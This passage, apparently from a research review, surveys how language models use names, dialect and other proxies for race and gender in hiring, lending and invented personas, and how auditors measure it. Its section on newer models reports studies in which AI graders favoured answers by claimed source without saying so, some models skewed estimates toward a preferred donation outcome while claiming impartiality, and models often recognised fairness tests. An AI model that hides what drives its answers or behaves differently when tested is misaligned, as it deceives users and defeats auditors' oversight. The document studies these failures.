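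Arcuschin and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds, because their strict tests exclude weaker effects. Strict tests can also exaggerate the effects that pass, since a modest effect is more likely to pass when chance has inflated it. In a follow-up, the researchers rewrote the résumé pairs for nine hiring concepts three times and ran them all on Gemma 3 12B. The four concepts reported in the earlier search, which concerned race, gender and Spanish, changed acceptance by an average of 1.6 points. The five unreported concepts, such as willingness to relocate and basic software skills, changed it by 2.0 points. In this model, race and gender, which should not affect the decision at all, mattered no more than fairly minor details.

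### Reasons for refusing a mortgage

The mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which only the neighbourhood's figures changed, also tested the reasons models give. Each model had to choose its reasons from nine standard codes, such as debt-to-income ratio, collateral and credit history. Llama 3.1 8B denied some applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York in both versions. For these, it cited collateral in 39.7% of the original versions and 25.4% of those with a mostly White neighbourhood, although the size of the loan relative to the property's value was the same in both.

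A finance-specialised version of Llama cited credit history for 52.6% of the applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of the matched versions, although the prompt contained no credit history. An applicant given this reason might spend months repairing a credit record that had played no part in the decision.

Mistral 7B gave the reason code "Other" for 51.3% of its denials in Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 7.7% in mostly White ones. Agarwal and colleagues criticise this code as vague and hard to contest. But none of the other codes covers the neighbourhood's racial make-up, so "Other" may have been the most accurate answer available. The experiment can't show whether the models would have cited the neighbourhood if they had been able to write their own reasons.

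*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that auditors should compare explanations even when the decisions are equal. It gives the example of two equally qualified applicants, one of whom learns which gap to address before reapplying while the other receives a curt rejection. Mistral came close to this when it gave unequal reasons for nearly equal decisions.

### Evidence from newer models

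Models released in 2026 still leave some influences on their decisions out of their reasoning. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade answers that were all written by one language model but labelled as the work of different ones. The agents gave higher grades to answers labelled with the names of more capable models, and their reports mostly gave no sign that the labels had mattered. An employer's screening program might treat the name of a famous university in the same way.

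In another test, models estimated a quantity after learning that their answer would decide whether a donation went to a good or a bad cause. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until the good cause would get the donation, while claiming to be unbiased. Qwen models more often said they were aiming for that result. Disclosure varied by model, as it did with Grok and GPT-4.1.

Luo and colleagues asked newer models questions about people who differed in traits such as race or disability, then compared the details that influenced the answers with those the models cited in their explanations. In a sample of 100 questions, Qwen3.5-27B understated the influence of 12 details and overstated that of 25 others. The researchers then deleted every detail that the model's explanation had not credited and asked again, which reduced the number of understated details from 12 to 6. On a résumé, this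 method might remove the applicant's name but keep any proxy that the explanation had cited.

It is less clear whether names still affect newer models' decisions, and so whether there is an effect for these models to leave out of their explanations. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction. In hiring, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point, so an effect of three to five points would have been obvious.

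The two experiments differ in ways that could explain part of the contrast. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles per task. They also mostly switched reasoning off, so their results do not show what reasoning the models would have written. They found that models usually recognised a fairness test when one request showed the same profile under several names. A model that recognises a test might write more careful reasoning than it would for an ordinary applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues reduced this risk by showing each version separately.

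## Which cues does a model choose to portray a group?

A model that invents a person has to make up the same details that an auditor would vary, such as the person's name, neighborhood and hobbies. If asked for a Mexican American accountant in Los Angeles, it could easily produce Marisol Reyes of Boyle Heights, who dances folklórico. Such a person might well exist, but a thousand profiles like hers would give a distorted picture of Mexican American accountants.

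### Typical cues and diagnostic cues

A cue's *typicality* is the share of a group's members who have it. This can be very different from its *diagnosticity*, which is how much more common the cue is inside the group than outside.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population. If 2% of the group and 2% of everyone else have a certain name, knowing that someone has it doesn't help a reader guess whether they belong, because 10% of the people with the name are members, the same as in the whole population. Suppose a second name belongs to 0.2% of the group and 0.004% of everyone else. It is fifty times as common inside the group, and about 85% of the people who have it are members. A reader who guesses the group from this name will usually be right, but only one member in 500 has it.

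Some cues, such as the surname Garcia, do well on both measures. But a model that used only the ten most common Hispanic surnames would leave out the surnames of about six in seven Hispanic Americans.

The right measure depends on the task. An auditor who wants readers to notice that an applicant is Black needs a diagnostic name, even if few Black people have it. A researcher who wants a realistic set of invented people needs names and hobbies to appear about as often as they do in real life. Most details in most of those profiles will then reveal little about the person's group.

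### Why distinctive traits come to mind

People often describe a group by its most diagnostic traits even when these are rare, as Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, argue. In their model, a type of person comes to mind more easily for a group the higher this ratio is:

Pr(type | group) / Pr(type | comparison group).

This is the same quantity as diagnosticity. For example, Americans tend to think of Floridians as elderly, but only about 17% are over 65, and the largest share are between 19 and 44. Florida's age distribution is close to the whole country's but differs most among the over-65s, so these are the people who come to mind. Similarly, the Irish have a reputation for red hair, although only about 10% have it.

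Stereotypes of this kind contain a "kernel of truth". For example, Florida does have more elderly residents than other states. These stereotypes mislead most when two groups are similar and differ mainly in rare types, as is probably the case with many names and hobbies.

The comparison group matters too. Bordalo and colleagues showed people a collection of ordinary objects next to a second collection. When they changed only the second collection, people's estimates of what was in the first shifted towards whatever now distinguished it from the second. Speaking Spanish distinguishes Mexican Americans from most other Americans, but not from Guatemalan Americans, so someone asked to contrast Mexican Americans with Guatemalan Americans might think of folklórico instead.

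This theory is about people, and it fits some stereotypes better than others. In the research that Bordalo and colleagues review, people fairly consistently exaggerate differences between age groups and between political parties. For race and gender, many studies found that people's beliefs were roughly accurate, while others found that people exaggerated or underestimated the differences.

### When is a distinctive cue a stereotype?

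Choosing a diagnostic cue is not by itself evidence of a stereotype. If a prompt asks for a man's name that readers will recognise as Black, Jamal is a good answer and Michael is a poor one, even though more Black men are probably called Michael than Jamal.

Such a cue is more suspicious when the model adds it although neither the prompt nor the plot calls for it. Suppose a prompt asks for a story about a Chinese American plumber who finds a leak, and the model writes that the plumber practises kung fu. One such story proves little, since some plumbers do practise kung fu. An auditor would have to generate many stories and count how many include it. If the plumber practised kung fu in 30% of them, and 1% of Chinese Americans did, the model would be overrepresenting the practice thirtyfold.

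But models also repeat themselves when they are not portraying any particular group. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. With an ordinary prompt, a model gave its favourite name, often Elara or Elias, to more than a fifth of its characters on average. To measure this, the researchers calculated how often two characters drawn at random from one model's stories would share a name:

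Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of named characters and cᵢ is the number with name i. The average was 7.3%.

These favourites have little to do with real popularity. In every language except French, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most popular in the civil registry. Leo came first on both French lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births.

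An auditor therefore needs a baseline. If a model gives 20% of its Black characters the same name, that could be a stereotype or the model's usual repetitiveness. Measuring how often its White characters share a name would help to tell which. If names repeat equally often in both groups, but the Black characters are called Jamal and Tyrone while the White characters have names that people of any race might have, the model is using names to signal race only for the Black characters.

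Banning the names a model overuses may not solve the problem. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned 20 such names, the most common name's share fell to 8%, but many models began to overuse other names, such as Hemlock. The share of characters with names found in the civil registries also fell by more than half. A developer who banned Jamal might get another stereotypical name, or one that no real person has.

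### Do models exaggerate differences between groups?

The most direct test of the theory on language models concerns politics. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2023 and 2024 to place the Republican and Democratic parties on scales for issues such as health insurance. They compared the answers with the positions that supporters of each party had given in a national survey. Exaggeration is measured by γ in

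predicted average = true average + γ × (true average − other party's true average).

If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. Suppose Republicans actually average 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3.5. Survey respondents asked to make the same predictions had a γ of 0.44, which would place Republicans at 4.9. GPT-4's γ of 0.89 would place them at 5.4, and the γ of 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro would place them at about 6.2. All six models exaggerated more than people did, though the estimates varied widely across the ten questions. People reliably exaggerate about politics, so models trained on their writing may exaggerate less about race or gender.

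The way a prompt asks about a group may also affect how a model portrays it. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how accurately a classifier could distinguish social groups using models' answers. When GPT-4o mini and a Llama model answered directly in the role of an individual, accuracy was near chance in most of the domains tested. When they predicted how members of a group would answer, accuracy was far higher than for real people's predictions. It reached 99.9% for GPT-4o mini's predictions in the personality domain.

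Overweighting diagnostic traits could cause this, but so could always giving the most likely answer. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men associate a certain word with home. Such a model will make the association for every woman it portrays and for no man. A classifier could then use that answer to separate the simulated women and men perfectly, although it would be right about only 60% of real people.

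### Generated personas

Researchers and companies use models to write *personas*, descriptions of invented people who stand in for customers or survey respondents. An early study, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky's *Marked Personas* (2023), used ordinary-language prompts to measure stereotypes in the models of the time. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions that present themselves as members of a race, describes another study in which words such as "immigrant", "kimchi" and "sanfrancisco" characterised Asian personas. The term "algorithmic othering", introduced in that second study, refers to the way models emphasise demographic markers when they describe minorities.

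Kimchi, for example, is a diagnostic but untypical cue for Asian Americans. It is a Korean dish, and most Asian Americans are not of Korean descent. Many of them may eat it anyway, but it would be strange to mention in a description of an Indian American software tester.

Human writers also stereotype, but participants in *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) found AI-generated personas more stereotypical than human-written ones. The study compared ten AI-generated personas with ten by specialists in human-computer interaction who had little experience of writing personas. Participants also found the AI-generated ones clearer, more informative and more positive. Twenty personas are too few to draw many conclusions about any particular group.

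In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model writes more of a persona's description. They started with combinations of age, sex, race and state drawn from census data, then had six open-weight models add increasing amounts of detail, producing about a million personas. Models then answered survey questions in the role of each persona. The more of the description a model had written, the further the answers generally moved from real Americans' opinions. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote free-form descriptions, the personas voted for the Democratic candidate in every state in the 2024 presidential election, although the Republican actually won 31 states.

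Because the census details stayed the same, the shift must have come from what the models added. The added text also became more positive in tone, and in some tests the personas increasingly favored environmentally friendly cars and preferred the film *La La Land* to *Transformers*. These results show that a persona with the right race, age and state can still be unrepresentative in other respects, but they do not show that models stereotype minorities more than other people.

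### When the prompt names no group

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave models completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the person who might have given those answers, including gender, race and sexual orientation. GPT-4o made 99% of its personas White. Across ten sets of 826 personas, only about four were Black.

The questionnaire contained no information about race, so White was a typical answer but not a diagnostic one. A model that always named the largest racial group in the United States would produce a similar result. When the prompt names no group, the model makes almost everyone White. When the prompt names a minority, the evidence from Asian personas suggests that the model may draw unusual attention to the group.

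The researchers then changed the answers to give every person the maximum score for psychoticism, which in this questionnaire means traits such as disregard for rules and convention, not psychotic illness. The share of GPT-4o's personas who were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%, and the share who were LGBTQ+ from 30% to 94%.

A real correlation could hardly justify such figures. If 1% of people were non-binary and the maximum score were ten times as common among them as among everyone else, about 9% of the people with that score would be non-binary. GPT-4o seems to have chosen a group it associates with unconventional people and largely ignored how small the group is, much as the theory of stereotypes would predict.

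GPT-3.5 did not show this pattern. Only 0.3% of its personas were non-binary even at the maximum score, and about 90% were women in every condition. The experiment used only older models, so the figures may not apply to those of late 2026, but they show that two models can generate very different personas from the same answers.

### Names for speakers of a dialect

In their small dialect experiment, Ullasci and colleagues asked models for three possible names for each writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested names such as Deshawn and Jamal only for the sentences in African American English. Its suggestions for the standard English versions included Alex, Casey and Sarah. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini gave similar names for both versions, such as John and Jesse.

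The prompt required names, and the dialect was one of the few clues available to Claude. Most speakers of African American English are Black, so a name that is more common among Black Americans is a defensible guess rather than simply a stereotype. John is also a defensible guess, because many Black men have that name.

Claude's suggestions are stronger evidence of a stereotype if it suggested little else. Most Black parents don't choose distinctive names, so a realistic list of names for Black writers would consist mainly of names that many White people also have. The experiment is too small to show how far Claude's suggestions differed from such a list. The researchers also set the models' *temperature*, which controls how much their answers vary, to the minimum, so a model with a slight preference for Jamal would tend to suggest Jamal every time.

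Some of the sentences also contain very little evidence of race. One pair differs only in "figuring" and "figurin", and speakers of many American dialects drop the final g. A model that suggested Deshawn from "figurin" alone would have much less evidence than one that suggested it from "I be workin long hours". The results combine all 15 sentences, so they do not show whether Claude treated these cases differently.

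The gender of the names is better evidence of a stereotype. The models suggested mostly men's names for writers of African American English, although the dialect gives no reason to think a writer is a man. As Ullasci and colleagues suggest, the models may associate the dialect with Black men in particular.

### Places and schools

Much less evidence exists about which places and schools models choose. One clue is that the word "sanfrancisco" appears in the Asian personas. In the 2020 Census, about 1.5% of Asian Americans lived in the city of San Francisco, compared with about 0.2% of everyone else. Asian Americans were therefore roughly eight times as likely to live there, though only a small share of them did.

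In the housing experiment, some models steered buyers towards areas where the buyers' own group was more common. That experiment is closer to a proper test, but recommending a home is a different task from describing where a typical member of a group lives, and a model could do one well and the other badly.

The evidence on schools is little more than anecdotal. Li and colleagues illustrate their paper with a generated persona of a 27-year-old man of Chinese ancestry who has a degree from Columbia University, works as a data analyst, practises Mandarin and plays basketball. Mandarin is diagnostic of his ancestry, and basketball is a common hobby among young American men. A Columbia degree is not typical of any large group, and one persona is not enough to tell whether it reflects a stereotype about Asian Americans or a general tendency to give personas impressive degrees.

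An auditor could easily run a larger test by asking a model for a thousand profiles of Black college graduates and counting how many attended a historically Black college. About one in ten Black students attends one, so if half of the invented graduates had gone to Howard or Spelman, the model would be relying heavily on a diagnostic cue. The auditor would also need profiles of White graduates, to check whether the model favours famous colleges for everyone.

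### Stereotyped cues in audit material

Auditors also have to choose cues, and some deliberately choose stereotypes. Tan and colleagues did this for their Singapore résumés, drawing on local knowledge and documented community activities, such as playing in a kompang ensemble (a Malay drum group) or performing the Indian dance Bharatanatyam. They stress that people of any ethnicity or gender might have any of these markers.

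The models and volunteers recognised the intended groups, which shows that these résumés point to a group, but not that many of its members have résumés like them. The résumés become less typical when an auditor combines several markers. If one member in ten has each of four markers, and the markers are independent, only one in 10,000 has all four. Real markers overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but such a profile would still be unusual. It is hard to say whether such profiles overstate the effect on hiring, since a vivid set of hobbies might help an applicant.

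Other groups have no obvious markers, which may be one reason models seldom recognised the White applicants invented by Keita and colleagues. The White versions mentioned a university alumni network, volunteer mentoring and education at "majority-population institutions", a phrase few real applicants would use to describe their college. The models recognised more of the Native American versions, but still only 48%.

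Stereotypes in the test material can also reappear as a finding. In the same experiment, the models wrote short recommendations that used more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness when describing the female versions. But those versions already contained words such as "understanding", and the difference shrank sharply when the researchers removed the inserted words from the analysis.

Automated changes to a text can produce unlikely people. In the search for hidden influences by Arcuschin and colleagues, the software gave a Hindu affiliation to a loan applicant called "Miguel Garcia". Few Americans with that name would be Hindu. Because the name stayed the same in both versions of the application, the comparison still measures the effect of the religious sentence on this applicant. It is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a Hindu with an Indian name, because the model may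 have responded to the unusual combination.

The search's quality check was not designed to catch this, because it did not test how common such a person would be. The software also made other odd changes to signal gender. It turned Neil into "Neila", a name whose rarity alone might affect a model, and added the word "male" before a job title, which hardly any applicant would do.

The problem is more serious when a model also writes the qualifications. In *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?* (Bano, Gunatilake and Hoda, 2025), GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot invented software engineers and then chose the best candidates for four jobs. Both favoured men and White candidates, particularly for senior posts. The researchers had changed only the gender of each profile, so the comparison between men and women is reasonably fair, but they did not do the same for race. One invented candidate, Ethan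 Brown, was already a senior engineer who mentored junior colleagues. If the models gave White candidates better careers, that could partly explain why they chose those candidates for senior posts. The researchers checked the qualifications by hand, but giving the same career to people of different races would have been a more reliable safeguard.

Even real names can be unrepresentative of a group if a model selects them, as an embedding model did for Törnberg, because a name can score high for Arab identity without being common among Arab Americans.

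### Checking cues against real people

Population data can reveal many of these problems before an audit begins. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) used such data in the other direction, from occupation to group. It had four models invent workers in 41 occupations, then compared the workers' race and gender with official American labour statistics. An auditor who starts with the group could compare names with birth and census records, neighbourhoods with census data, and colleges with enrolment figures. Hobbies are harder to check because few surveys ask about something as specific as silat, and fewer also record each person's ethnicity in enough detail.

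Members of a group can help to judge whether a portrayal of it is realistic, because they may notice a caricature that other readers accept. *Stereotypically Yours* describes an experiment with chatbots that used African American English or queer slang. Speakers of African American English preferred a chatbot that used standard English, and participants from both groups called the dialect and slang versions "unnatural" and "a mockery". Most of the volunteers who judged the Singapore résumés were Chinese, so their approval is limited evidence that the Malay and Indian versions were realistic.

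Asking these reviewers "Which group does this person belong to?" tests whether a cue is recognisable, and a caricature will usually pass. Asking "How many people do you know who are like this?" is a better test of whether the cue is typical. An auditor could then run the experiment twice, once with the most recognisable cues and once with cues sampled at their actual rates in the group. If a hiring gap appears only in the first version, it may affect few real applicants.

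## What does a model add when it is given only a name?

People who ask a language model to write their résumé rarely supply everything that belongs in one. The model fills the gaps with details that seem to fit. If the request contains little besides a name, the name strongly influences those details, even if the request doesn't mention race or gender. A model asked to write a résumé for Marisol Reyes might well list Spanish as a language, because people with such names often speak Spanish in the texts it learned from.

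The invented Spanish then becomes a cue in its own right, although the real Reyes may not speak a word of it.

### Careers invented from a name

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, asked GPT-3.5 to write ten résumés for each of 32 full names, 320 in all. The names included four for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The researchers took them from a validated list, choosing names that readers were about equally likely to associate with the working class and the middle class, and unlikely to associate with immigrants. They told the model that the person was applying for a position in the United States and requested education, skills and up to three jobs with exact dates, but gave no occupation, age or qualifications. They coded the résumés by hand.

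Most of what the model added had nothing to do with the name. Every applicant's highest degree was a bachelor's. All graduation dates fell between 2010 and 2022, and 94.4% of the résumés included an internship. Nobody had worked in health care, manufacturing, transport or food service, which together employ tens of millions of Americans. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that many sample résumés online are for students leaving college, so the model may have learned to write that kind.

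The model gave White, Black and Hispanic women less work experience than men in the same group. White women had about 16 months less than White men, a large difference when most applicants had worked for only a few years. Asian men had about 18 months less than White men, and Asian women about 16 months less, so Asian women were not behind Asian men.

The researchers also rated the seniority of each job from 0, for work that needs no college degree, to 3, for senior posts. Women's jobs scored about half a point lower, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers also looked for career breaks that might suggest maternity leave and found no difference between men and women. Many résumés had nine-month gaps, but these mostly fell between internships.

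Names also affected whether the applicant seemed to have a foreign background. Spanish appeared on 65% of the résumés with Hispanic names, and 45% of those with Asian names mentioned languages, most often Mandarin. Résumés with White or Black names seldom mentioned languages. Three of the 80 Hispanic résumés included work and education in Mexico, and 15 of the 80 Asian ones included work and education in Asia. None of the 160 White and Black résumés included work or education outside the United States. Only one résumé, for a Hispanic woman, had an extra section stating that she held a green card, the American permit for permanent residents, although the prompt hadn't mentioned her right to work.

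It is not clear that the model exaggerated. About two-thirds of Hispanic Americans speak Spanish at home, so Spanish is common within the group as well as a cue that distinguishes it from others. More than half of Asian Americans are immigrants. But accurate averages don't help an applicant whose résumé lists the wrong language or country. The researchers had also avoided names that suggest immigrants, and the model's résumés still listed a foreign education for some of these applicants.

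The occupations followed familiar stereotypes. Most engineering and computing jobs went to men, especially Asian men, while most administrative, business and retail jobs went to women. No applicant with a Black name had worked in engineering, but the 320 résumés contained only 23 engineering jobs. Since each résumé could list three jobs, those 23 may have belonged to as few as eight people. If so, a group with a quarter of the résumés would include none of the eight about 10% of the time by chance.

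Armstrong and colleagues had the same model score finished résumés under the same 32 names, and the differences were much less pronounced. When asked for an overall rating out of 100, GPT-3.5 scored White names about 1.1 points above Asian names, 0.9 above Black names and 0.8 above Hispanic names. When asked how likely it was to interview or hire the applicant, it showed no detectable difference by race. This is plausibly because a finished résumé leaves little to guess. When the model had to write the résumé, only the name distinguished one applicant from another.

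GPT-3.5 is an old model, and with only four names per group, one or two unusual names could have influenced the results. The experiment is better evidence that a name can shape the career a model invents than of what a current model would write.

### Real skills and invented details

Most job seekers would give a model more than their name. Leininger and colleagues tested this case with 30 profiles from a German job-matching service. Each profile contained a real person's answers to a questionnaire about skills, education, languages and the kind of work they wanted, but no name, age or gender. The researchers combined every profile with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. Men and women shared surnames, as with Emre and Havva Eren, so only the first name could reveal gender. The researchers set every applicant's age to 40.

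Each of the five models wrote 1,200 résumés. The prompt instructed each model to act as a career coach and to fill in missing information realistically. The questionnaire did not name employers, universities or dates, so the models were left to invent these details.

The researchers then anonymised the results by deleting the section with personal details and removing names elsewhere. German job titles often show gender, so they also changed *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*, and replaced both *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) with a combined form.

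To find out whether gender was still recoverable, they trained a classifier on the remaining words. It gave each word in a résumé the weight

count × [log(N / n) + 1],

where the count is how often the word appears in that résumé, N is the total number of résumés and n is the number that contain the word. A word that appears twice in one résumé and at least once in all 1,200 has a weight of 2. If only 120 of the résumés contain it, the weight rises to about 6.6. Rare words therefore count for more, though the researchers dropped any that appeared in fewer than ten résumés.

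The classifier, a logistic regression, multiplied each weight by a coefficient and added up the results to get a score s, which it converted into a probability:

P(man) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

A positive coefficient means the word points to a man, and a negative one means it points to a woman. A penalty on large coefficients reduced most of them to zero, so the classifier relied on only a handful of words. The researchers trained it on the résumés from 80% of the profiles and tested it on the rest, so recognising a particular person's skills would not help. They repeated this with 30 different splits. Guessing would be right half the time.

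| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for German or Turkish name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.6% | 50.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the classifier needed about five words on average. The most useful was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which indicated a woman. The combined form of *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, the masculine and feminine words for a specialist, indicated a man. The models had apparently called men *Fachmann* but rarely called women *Fachfrau*, using the neutral word instead. Merging the two forms therefore did not hide gender, because the choice between a gendered and a neutral word still revealed it. With Gemini, *Fachkraft* again indicated women, while *Profi* (a professional) indicated men.

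These differences reveal gender without obviously making either applicant look better. Qwen3-8B used *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented) more for men. But when the researchers counted words from established lists of assertive and communal language, they found no consistent difference between men and women across the models. They caution that being able to infer gender from the text is not in itself evidence of discrimination.

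The weak result for Turkish origin contrasts with what GPT-3.5 did with Asian and Hispanic names. Part of the reason may be that the questionnaire included the languages the applicant spoke, so the models had less to invent. They still left some traces, such as references to Turkish as a mother tongue, but these were too uncommon to help the classifier much. A program that counts single words could also have missed rarer inventions, such as a different school in Ankara on each of several résumés. All the models were small or inexpensive and dated from 2024 and 2025, so larger models might leave different traces.

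### Writing and screening in 98 occupations

In November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan published a much larger study, *Automating inequality?*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It connects the writing of résumés with their evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), its main experiment used six models to produce 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation. Antipov's Russian news report on the paper, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. Most of these are far more recent than the models in the German experiment.

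The prompts in the main experiment stated the applicant's gender, a more obvious cue than a name. The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender 81% of the time. These résumés were in English, so German grammar cannot be the only reason model-written résumés reveal gender.

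The models then scored the applicants. In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's. In occupations where they hold more than 80%, women's scores were higher by about the same amount. Across all 98 occupations, the gap was close to zero.

A gap of 2.7% is small, but it can matter near a cutoff. In a simulation of hiring for the occupations with the fewest women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. These results are for invented applicants, and the researchers did not measure how many real people lost a job.

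Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks the opposite effects explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. They probably explain some of the disagreement. For example, the models that favoured women in Texas were assessing applicants for teaching jobs, and most American schoolteachers are women. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that several models favoured women for a software job, although about four in five workers in that occupation are men. The occupation has too many women to fall in the Bocconi study's most male-dominated group, but the result still goes against the general pattern, so differences in models and prompts must matter too.

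The models also suggested salaries and, when told the applicant's gender, recommended an average of 1.6% less for women than for comparable men. On a monthly salary of $5,000, that is about $79, or roughly $950 a year. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186 a month. According to Antipov, the researchers worry that a woman who asks a model what salary to request may treat the lower figure as objective and ask the employer for less.

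In a separate test, the researchers used a name to signal gender. Five of the six models still recommended less for women in the occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. Results for a stated gender therefore don't reliably predict how a particular model will respond to a name.

Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered a plan for an experiment in which a model is told that the job seeker is a woman, that the job seeker is a man, or nothing about gender. The neutral version makes it possible to tell whether a model adds helpfulness to women's résumés or removes it from men's, which are different faults that would produce the same gap.

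### When one model writes and another judges

Increasingly, job applicants use one model to write their résumés and employers use another to screen them. If the first model leaves traces of gender in the text, the second can respond to them even when it isn't given the name.

Let S(T, g) be the score that the screening model gives to text T when it believes the applicant's gender is g. Tₘ is the text the writing model produces for a man, and T_w is the text it produces for a woman who supplied the same facts. The full gap between them is

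S(Tₘ, man) − S(T_w, woman) = [S(Tₘ, man) − S(T_w, man)] + [S(T_w, man) − S(T_w, woman)].

Only the text changes in the first bracket, and only the stated gender changes in the second. In an invented example, a man and a woman have each run a warehouse shift with twelve workers. The writing model describes the man as having "led" the team and the woman as having "supported" it. The screening model gives the man 82 points and the woman 79, but would give her résumé 80 under a man's name. Of the three-point gap, two points come from the wording and one from the name.

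An auditor who swaps the names on finished résumés will find only the one-point penalty, because the text stays the same. Most of the hiring audits described earlier worked this way, so they could not detect disadvantages that a model had introduced when writing the text. Hiding the name would remove the one-point penalty, but the woman would still be two points behind.

In the Bocconi study, the models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed the stated gender. The wording the models themselves had chosen also affected their scores. Giving the writing model details of an applicant's education and experience made the résumés for men and women more alike, but did not remove the bias in scoring.

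An earlier working paper, apparently from the same project, found that the models discriminated against women, and did so more when they both wrote and screened the applications, according to Elass's summary. In the published study, the average gap across all occupations is close to zero. The change could come from newer models, a different set of jobs or both.

The salary experiment by Keita and colleagues showed that wording can affect the judging model. In a further check, male-coded descriptions raised the suggested salary by $589 (uncertainty range $307 to $885) when the name stayed the same. Changing only the name and pronouns raised it by $63, which could easily be chance. But the researchers made the descriptions differ on purpose, and a model given only a man's or a woman's name might choose less contrasting words. *Fachkraft* and *Profi*, for instance, may have no effect on a score.

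The employer's software can also perform both steps, if one model summarises each application and another scores the summary. Summaries that mention men's promotions and women's teamwork would do the same damage as résumés written that way. The evidence on this step is limited but fairly reassuring, since GPT-3.5's preferences in the Texas experiment stayed much the same when Gaebler and colleagues left out the summaries.

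The texts that models write may influence later models. In *Are Hiring Algorithms Favouring Older Men Over Women?*, Quinn reports on a study by researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Berkeley of 1.4 million online images and videos and the output of nine language models. The images, videos and model output routinely presented women as younger than men. The models also portrayed women as less experienced, as GPT-3.5 did in its invented résumés. The researchers warn of a self-fulfilling cycle. This could happen if people publish model-written résumés and developers train new models on them, but it would depend on how much of this text ends up in the training data and whether developers correct for it.

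## What reduces the effect of proxies, and what does it cost?

An employer who wants to stop a proxy from affecting decisions can delete it from the application, tell the model to ignore it, or alter the model's internal calculations. Deletion is the oldest approach, and most of the evidence on it comes from trials with human recruiters.

### Anonymous applications in France, Australia and Finland

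In 2006 France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the rules needed to enforce it. The state employment agency instead ran a voluntary trial in 2009 and 2010, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. The research network J-PAL describes the design in *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. The agency invited larger firms that had asked it to preselect applicants, and 62% of them (1,005 firms) took part. An agent picked suitable applicants for each job. The firm then received, at random, either their ordinary résumés or versions without the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age and family details.

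With ordinary résumés, the firms' interview rate for minority applicants (immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods) was 2.4 percentage points lower than for others. The gap was 13 points with anonymous résumés, and the gap in hiring also widened by 3.7 points.

Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the firms that volunteered were unusually favourable to minority applicants, and anonymisation prevented them from acting on this. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, these firms were twice as likely to interview minority applicants as the firms that declined. The second is that minority applicants more often had gaps in employment, which these firms seem to have overlooked when they knew the applicant's background. An anonymous résumé still showed the gaps but not the circumstances that might have excused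 them. France abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results.

An Australian experiment also found that names helped the groups that anonymisation was meant to protect. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 public servants to shortlist five of 16 invented candidates for a senior post. One group saw CVs with numbers instead of names. Two other groups saw the same CVs with names, but the candidate called Gary Richards in one group was called Wendy Richards in the other. A woman's name made a CV 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted than the numbered version, and a man's name made it 3.2% less likely. An average CV had a 31% chance of being shortlisted, so if these are relative changes, each is only about one percentage point.

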